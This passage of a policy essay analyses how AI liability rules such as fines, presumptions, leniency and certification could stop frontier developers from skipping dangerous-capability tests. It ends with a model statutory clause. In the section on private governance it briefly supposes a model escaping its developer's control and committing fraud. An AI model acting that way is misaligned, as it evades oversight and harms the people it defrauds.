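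A developer that puts the chance of a dangerous capability at 20% isn't willfully blind, because it doesn't think the capability is highly probable. But a 20% chance that a model can help make a pathogen is surely a substantial risk, so the developer would face the $10 million penalty if an AI law used the False Claims Act's definition. Company D probably would too, because a developer can recklessly disregard the truth without making any effort to avoid it.

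Testing would again be cheaper only if the enforcer could prove its case more than about 66% of the time, and here it would have to prove what managers were thinking before release. A company whose managers never wrote down the 20% estimate would be harder to catch, and one whose managers never considered the question might escape altogether. Arnold & Porter's *Is There FCA Objective Recklessness* (2024) points out that the Supreme Court left open whether a company is reckless if it ignores an obvious risk it wasn't aware of. Legislators could settle this for AI by defining recklessness to include ignoring risks that would be obvious to any competent frontier developer.

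### HIPAA's four tiers

HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of medical records, has a penalty scale that resembles the one in the July 2025 draft of SB 53 but treats ignorance differently. The table shows the amounts that HIPAA Journal gives for each violation. The official annual cap is $2,190,294 in every tier.

| Tier | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know | $145 | $73,011 |
| Reasonable cause | $1,461 | $73,011 |
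| Willful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $14,602 | $73,011 |
| Willful neglect, not corrected | $73,011 | $2,190,294 |

The Department of Health and Human Services set these amounts in January 2026 in its *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment*. The title of Verisk's *The Office of Management and Budget Cancels CMPs Inflation Adjustments for 2026* indicates that the White House budget office canceled the next round of increases, so the amounts should still apply. In practice, the department applies lower limits in three of the four tiers, under a 2019 notice that it hasn't withdrawn.

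The name of HIPAA's lowest penalty tier is misleading. According to Haynes Boone's *Increase in Civil Monetary Penalties for Violations of HIPAA* (2024), the tier covers a violator that did not know and "would not have known through exercising reasonable diligence". A hospital that never checked who could open its patients' files therefore can't claim the lowest penalty just because it didn't know about a leak. By contrast, in the July draft of SB 53, an unknowing violation stayed on a lower tier no matter how little the developer had done to find out.

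HIPAA's minimum penalties are useful too. They rise tenfold from the first tier to the second and tenfold again to the third, so an official can't reduce the penalty for willful neglect to a few hundred dollars. SB 53 sets only a maximum. HIPAA also rewards mitigation, since fixing the problem within 30 days cuts the official maximum penalty for willful neglect by about 97%.

### A separate fine for skipping the test

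All three laws require someone to work out what a company knew or should have known. Under a duty to test, like the one in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, no one has to work that out.

Suppose legislators keep the $0.1 million and $10 million penalties and add a fine for skipping the test, which applies even if the model is harmless. If the authorities punish half of these breaches, the fine has to exceed about $1.3 million, as in the European case. SB 53's maximum of $1 million would be slightly too low even for this cheap test. If the test cost $10 million, the fine would have to exceed about $20.3 million. A fixed sum could soon become too small, so legislators should tie the fine to the developer's revenue or to the cost of a proper test.

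Under this duty, the developer can no longer save money by staying ignorant, and the $10 million penalty still gives it a reason to fix what it finds.

A government agency could choose the tests, rather than leaving the choice to developers or to a statute that could become outdated. It could publish a list of dangers with a minimum test for each, and revise both every year. Developers would have to run those tests, plus any better ones that had become standard in the industry. The agency would need to hire specialists whom AI companies also want.

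### Stopping token tests

A developer could respond to a fine for skipping tests by running the quick test described earlier, which costs $0.05 million and finds the capability only 10% of the time. Including mitigation and fines for the dangers it misses, the quick test would cost about $0.079 million, compared with $0.662 million for the thorough test. If the fine for inadequate testing were $2 million, the thorough test would be cheaper only if the authorities recognized the quick one as inadequate in more than about 58% of the cases they pursued.

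Other dangerous industries have faced the same problem. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, which found that the industry's governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Serious safety problems persisted while companies followed the formal procedures. In aviation, by contrast, software makers must keep records that let regulators trace their work throughout the life of the software, and outsiders validate it. The paper argues that these requirements helped the industry innovate by reducing uncertainty about liability.

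Records alone wouldn't expose a weak AI test, since a developer can keep perfect records of a test that is only a multiple-choice quiz. A regulator could learn more by asking the developer to remove the safeguards from an older model known to have the capability and run the same test on it. If the test doesn't detect the capability in the older model, a clean result on the new model is weak evidence that it lacks the capability. This check works only for capabilities that some model has already shown, and a test that catches an obvious case may still miss a subtle one.

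The law could also require developers to file their test plans before seeing any results, which would make it harder to drop the parts that went badly. The plan should say which results call for a follow-up test, so that a company like Company C would break the law by canceling it. Without such a rule, a developer could run the required test, get an alarming score and stop there.

### Presuming knowledge when a test is missing

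Legislators could instead have the law presume that a developer knew about a dangerous capability if it released the model without running the required test. If the presumption always holds, skipping the test costs $1 million on average. Testing still costs $0.662 million, because a developer that tests but misses the danger keeps the lower penalty. Testing therefore saves $0.338 million, more than twice what it saves under a flat $10 million penalty.

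Unlike the product-safety definition, the presumption does not require the enforcer to prove what the missing test would have found. Doubt counts against the company that could have settled it by testing, as in Wagner's proposal for toxic chemicals.

The objection is that the law would punish a company for knowing something it didn't know. Agule made a similar complaint about stretching the word "knowledge" to cover reckless people. Legislators could avoid this fiction by stating that the higher maximum applies both to developers that knew and to developers that skipped a required test. The company would then have fair notice and wouldn't have to be accused of lying.

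A developer that skipped a required test should also be able to defend itself by showing that the test would have missed the capability. Ignorance alone can't be a defense, since that would again reward developers for not testing. If courts judged this defense accurately, it would succeed in 20% of cases. Skipping the test would then cost $0.802 million on average, still more than testing. Testing remains cheaper as long as the defense succeeds in less than about 34% of cases.

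To use this defense, the developer could let an independent expert run the missing test on a saved copy of the model, using the methods available at release. If the developer had deleted every copy, the higher penalty would stand. American courts are much warier of such presumptions in criminal cases, where prosecutors must prove every element of the offense, so legislators should limit this one to civil fines.

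The presumption matters only if the model turns out to be dangerous, so it can't replace a fine for skipping the test. A developer would still skip the test if it put the chance that the model has the capability below about 12%, or below about 16% if the defense is available.

### Discounts for companies that report

Leniency for companies that report their own violations seems like a natural way to address their fear of what they might find. Under the False Claims Act, a company normally pays three times the government's loss, but a court can reduce that to twice the loss if the company reports the violation. On a loss of $30 million, reporting could reduce damages from $90 million to $60 million. To qualify, the company must hand over everything it knows within 30 days of first learning of the violation, cooperate fully, and come forward before any case has begun and before it knows of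 an investigation.

In the AI example, a similar discount would not lead the developer to test. Even if the law cut the $10 million penalty by 80% for a developer that reported the capability, a knowing violation would still cost $1 million on average, which is no cheaper than mitigation. A developer that knew of the capability would fix the model anyway, so it doesn't expect to pay the penalty and gains nothing from the discount. It avoids testing because of the cost of the test and the fix.

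A larger discount makes matters worse, because a developer that found the capability could report it, release the model unfixed and pay less than mitigation would cost. Even full immunity for reported findings would leave the cost of testing at $0.502 million, far above the $0.01 million cost of skipping it, and penalties would give a developer that did test no reason to fix what it found.

American environmental law has tried two kinds of leniency for companies that look for their own violations. Starting in 1993, a number of states made companies' voluntary environmental audits privileged, which kept them out of court, and some states added immunity for violations that companies reported and corrected. EPA opposed the privileges. Its 1995 policy instead reduces penalties for companies that find, promptly disclose and correct their own violations, but the agency can still recover whatever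 they gained by breaking the rules.

A privilege would be a poor model for AI. If the enforcer couldn't use the test results, it might be unable to prove what the developer knew, and the developer would face only the $0.1 million penalty. The developer would then have no financial reason to test or to fix what it found, just as under a flat penalty of that size. The public would also lose access to the best evidence about the danger.

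EPA's condition that the company correct the violation is more useful. Leniency can help when a developer tests a model carefully, releases it, and later finds a danger. Reporting the danger may turn a 50% chance of paying $0.1 million into a certainty. Waiving that penalty for a developer that promptly fixes the model removes a reason to fix it without reporting the danger. The waiver doesn't give the developer a reason to look for dangers, so the law would have to require tests after release as well.

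### Letting someone else run the test

If a government agency tests every model before release, the developer no longer decides whether its models are tested. If the agency pays for the same test and shares the results with the developer, the chance of releasing a dangerous model without mitigations falls from 20% to 4%, as it would if the developer had run the test itself.

Random inspections lower the chance much less, to only 18.4% if the agency tests one model in ten. They also don't lead the developer to run its own test, because waiting for the agency's free one is cheaper. Inspections work better alongside a fine for skipping the test, since inspectors can ask for the developer's results and check a sample of them.

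Private testers might have more expertise than an agency, but Ramakrishnan doubts that they are independent enough. Former employees of frontier developers founded many of the leading testing organizations and make up much of their staff. Some of these people may still own shares in the companies, and the organizations depend on the companies for voluntary access to their models. A tester that publishes an embarrassing result might be denied access to the next model. A legal right of access would remove that threat, and a levy on all frontier developers could pay testers without letting any company choose its own testers.

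### Extra damages for failing to investigate

Lawsuits could also penalize ignorance. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) suggests three responses to companies' fear of creating evidence that could be used against them. Legislators could require companies to investigate and document risks, make that work count as evidence that they weren't negligent, or replace negligence with strict liability for some risks. Ramakrishnan has since argued that strict liability would, at best, solve only part of the problem.

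In his 2026 article, Ramakrishnan sets out more specific options. A developer that loses a case to a victim would pay damages on top of compensation if it hadn't taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harmful incident. It would also pay extra if it hadn't hired competent, independent outsiders to investigate such risks periodically. After certain catastrophes, officers and directors of a company that hadn't hired such outsiders would be personally liable to compensate the victims. Unlike officers under the *Park* rule, they could avoid this liability by having the company hire outside investigators.

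Another option is to judge developers against their peers. A developer would face penalties or extra damages after a catastrophe if it had failed to use a precaution that a comparable company used, and that precaution might plausibly have prevented the harm. Its officers and directors could also be personally liable. Company D would risk these penalties if biology tests count as a precaution, since its rivals ran them. The rule would spread good practices quickly, but it could also pressure every developer to copy one company's eccentric or ineffective precaution. Developers might also informally agree not to adopt expensive precautions that the others would then have to match.

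Extra damages have to be much larger than a fine for skipping tests because they apply only when the model is dangerous and a victim wins. In the example, they would have to exceed $6.52 million if a victim won in half the cases where a model was dangerous. If a victim won in only 5% of those cases, because many dangerous models never cause harm and others cause harm without leaving evidence, they would have to exceed $65.2 million. A developer facing bankruptcy may be unable to pay even ordinary damages.

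Ramakrishnan acknowledges these limits and adds that a company that learns it has caused an enormous harm might take greater risks, hoping to earn enough to survive the lawsuit. He therefore thinks these measures should supplement a legal duty to investigate rather than replace it.

### Trading oversight for protection from lawsuits

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes that a government commission license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers would join voluntarily. In return, a certified developer would be immune from tort claims over harm that other people caused by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would remain liable for its own internal use, for example if a model escaped and committed fraud.

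Ball argues that AI is a basic technology like electricity or the telephone, and that nobody expects a phone company to compensate victims of phone fraud. He also worries that juries with no technical expertise would set the first safety standards, one unusual case at a time. The comparison with phone companies is weaker for dangerous capabilities, because a developer can test whether its model will explain how to make a pathogen, while a phone company can't easily find out which calls are fraudulent.

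In the example, the arrangement would make testing worthwhile if immunity were worth more than $0.652 million plus the certifier's fees. Even a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 billion judgment costs $1 million on average, so a large developer might well join. A small company that expects to go bankrupt after any disaster would gain less from immunity, though it may be the one that most needs an audit.

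Developers could shop for the most lenient certifier. To prevent this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's license, which would strip protection from all its clients. Careful developers would then have a reason to avoid a lax certifier. But the commission might hesitate to use a power that punishes several companies for one company's failure.

Victims would lose their claims against a certified developer that had been merely negligent. Ball suggests milder versions. Immunity could stop above a certain level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage, or the law could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless victims prove otherwise. A presumption would be fairer to victims, but fewer developers would seek certification.

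Protecting companies that follow a standard also discourages them from doing more than it requires, as van der Merwe and colleagues warn. Ball's exception for recklessness adds to this problem. A certified developer that runs an extra test and gets a worrying result could lose its immunity if it releases the model anyway, while a developer that ran only the tests on the certifier's list would keep it. The certifier would have to update its list often enough that developers couldn't use an outdated one to justify skipping tests.

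### Comparing the fixes

The table uses the original example. The percentages refer to cases that the authorities pursue.

| Fix | Is testing cheaper than skipping? | Penalty-based reason to mitigate | Fairness | What the enforcer must prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product-safety definition of knowledge | Yes, if courts find that the company should have known in over 66% of cases | Yes | Careless companies pay as much as knowing ones | What a missing test would have found |
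| False Claims Act definition | Yes, if the enforcer proves awareness of the risk in over 66% of cases | Yes | Only conscious risk-takers pay more | What managers believed |
| Fine for skipping the test | Yes, if the fine is above about $1.3m | Yes, from the $10m penalty | Developers of harmless models can pay, but they know the rule in advance | That the test is missing or inadequate |
| Presumption of knowledge | Yes, if the defense succeeds in under 34% of cases | Yes | A company may pay for knowledge it lacked, but has a defense | The missing test and the capability |
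| Discount of up to 80% for reporting | No | Yes | Rewards honesty | Little, because the company reports itself |
| Full immunity for reporting | No | No | Excuses companies that release known dangers | Nothing, once the company reports |
| Government test of every model | The developer has no choice | Yes | Treats all developers alike | The agency has its own results |
| Extra damages for not investigating | Yes, if they exceed about $6.5m and victims win half the time | Yes | Only developers that cause harm pay | Harm, its cause and the lack of investigation |
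| Certification for immunity | Yes, if immunity is worth more than $0.652m plus fees | Depends on the certifier | Some victims lose compensation | Recklessness, deceit or gross negligence, to remove immunity |

A fine for skipping the test is the best foundation because it works even when a model seems safe, and because a breach is easier to prove than under the other penalties. Its main weakness is that a company can avoid the fine by running a token test. The presumption helps deter this, because a company that relies on a poor test also risks the $10 million penalty.

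### A model clause

The following clause combines these two measures with narrower versions of some others. The amounts fit the invented example, but a real law would need much larger ones, linked to revenue.

> (1) Before releasing a frontier model, and every six months while it is available, the developer must test it for each capability on the Agency's list. The developer must use methods that meet the Agency's current standard and must follow up any result that suggests the model has a listed capability.
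>
> (2) A developer that breaches subsection (1) must pay at least $2 million, whether or not the model has a listed capability.
>
> (3) A developer that releases a model with a listed capability and without the required safeguards must pay up to $100,000. The maximum is $10 million if the developer (a) knew of the capability, (b) consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustified risk of it, or (c) breached subsection (1) for that capability, unless it proves that the required test would not have revealed it.
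>
> (4) A developer that complied with subsection (1), reports a capability within 15 days of finding it and promptly applies the required safeguards owes nothing under subsection (3) for the period before it found the capability.
>
> (5) The Agency may test any frontier model or appoint an independent assessor to do so, and the developer must provide the access they need.

The words "every six months while it is available" are needed because new abilities can be discovered in old models. If a developer had to test only once, before release, it could ignore better methods developed later for drawing out what its model can do.

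The phrase "each capability on the Agency's list" specifies what developers must look for. It protects Company E, whose model was dangerous in a way that no expert had foreseen. But a developer that discovered an unlisted danger could release the model without breaking this clause. The Agency would therefore need the power to add dangers quickly, and victims should keep their right to sue for negligence.

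The wording "shall follow up any result" applies to Company C, which canceled its second test after the first had an alarming result. The enforcer wouldn't have to show why managers canceled it.

A penalty for not testing could be written as "at least $2 million, whether or not the model has a listed capability." This sets a minimum, as HIPAA does, and makes testing cheaper than skipping it, even for a developer that is almost sure its model is harmless.

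The phrase "consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustified risk" borrows from the False Claims Act and covers a developer that completed the required tests but had other reasons to suspect a danger. The word "unjustified" protects a company that knows every test can miss something but has taken reasonable care.

The clause *"unless it proves that the required test would not have revealed it"* lets a developer that skipped the test avoid the higher maximum, but pleading ignorance is not enough. The developer would still owe at least $2 million for skipping the test. This defense applies only to paragraph (c), so a developer that actually knew of the danger couldn't use it.

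The clause "owes nothing under subsection (3) for the period before it found the capability" limits leniency to developers that tested properly and then fixed the problem. A developer that reported a danger and kept selling the unfixed model would face the $10 million maximum penalty from the day it learned of the danger.

The clause "The Agency may test any frontier model" lets the Agency check whether a developer's clean result is believable. The Agency can choose the assessor, so the developer can't replace one who publishes unfavorable results.

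Suppose that in the example the authorities punish half of the skipped tests and half of the dangerous releases, and impose the minimum fine for skipping and the maximum for a dangerous release. A developer that skips the test would pay about $1.8 million on average, compared with $0.662 million for testing and fixing what it finds. If the quick and thorough tests miss dangers independently of each other, the quick test costs the developer more than the thorough one as long as the authorities recognize it as inadequate in more than about 34% of the cases they pursue. With a $2 million fine for inadequate testing but no presumption, the threshold would be 58%.
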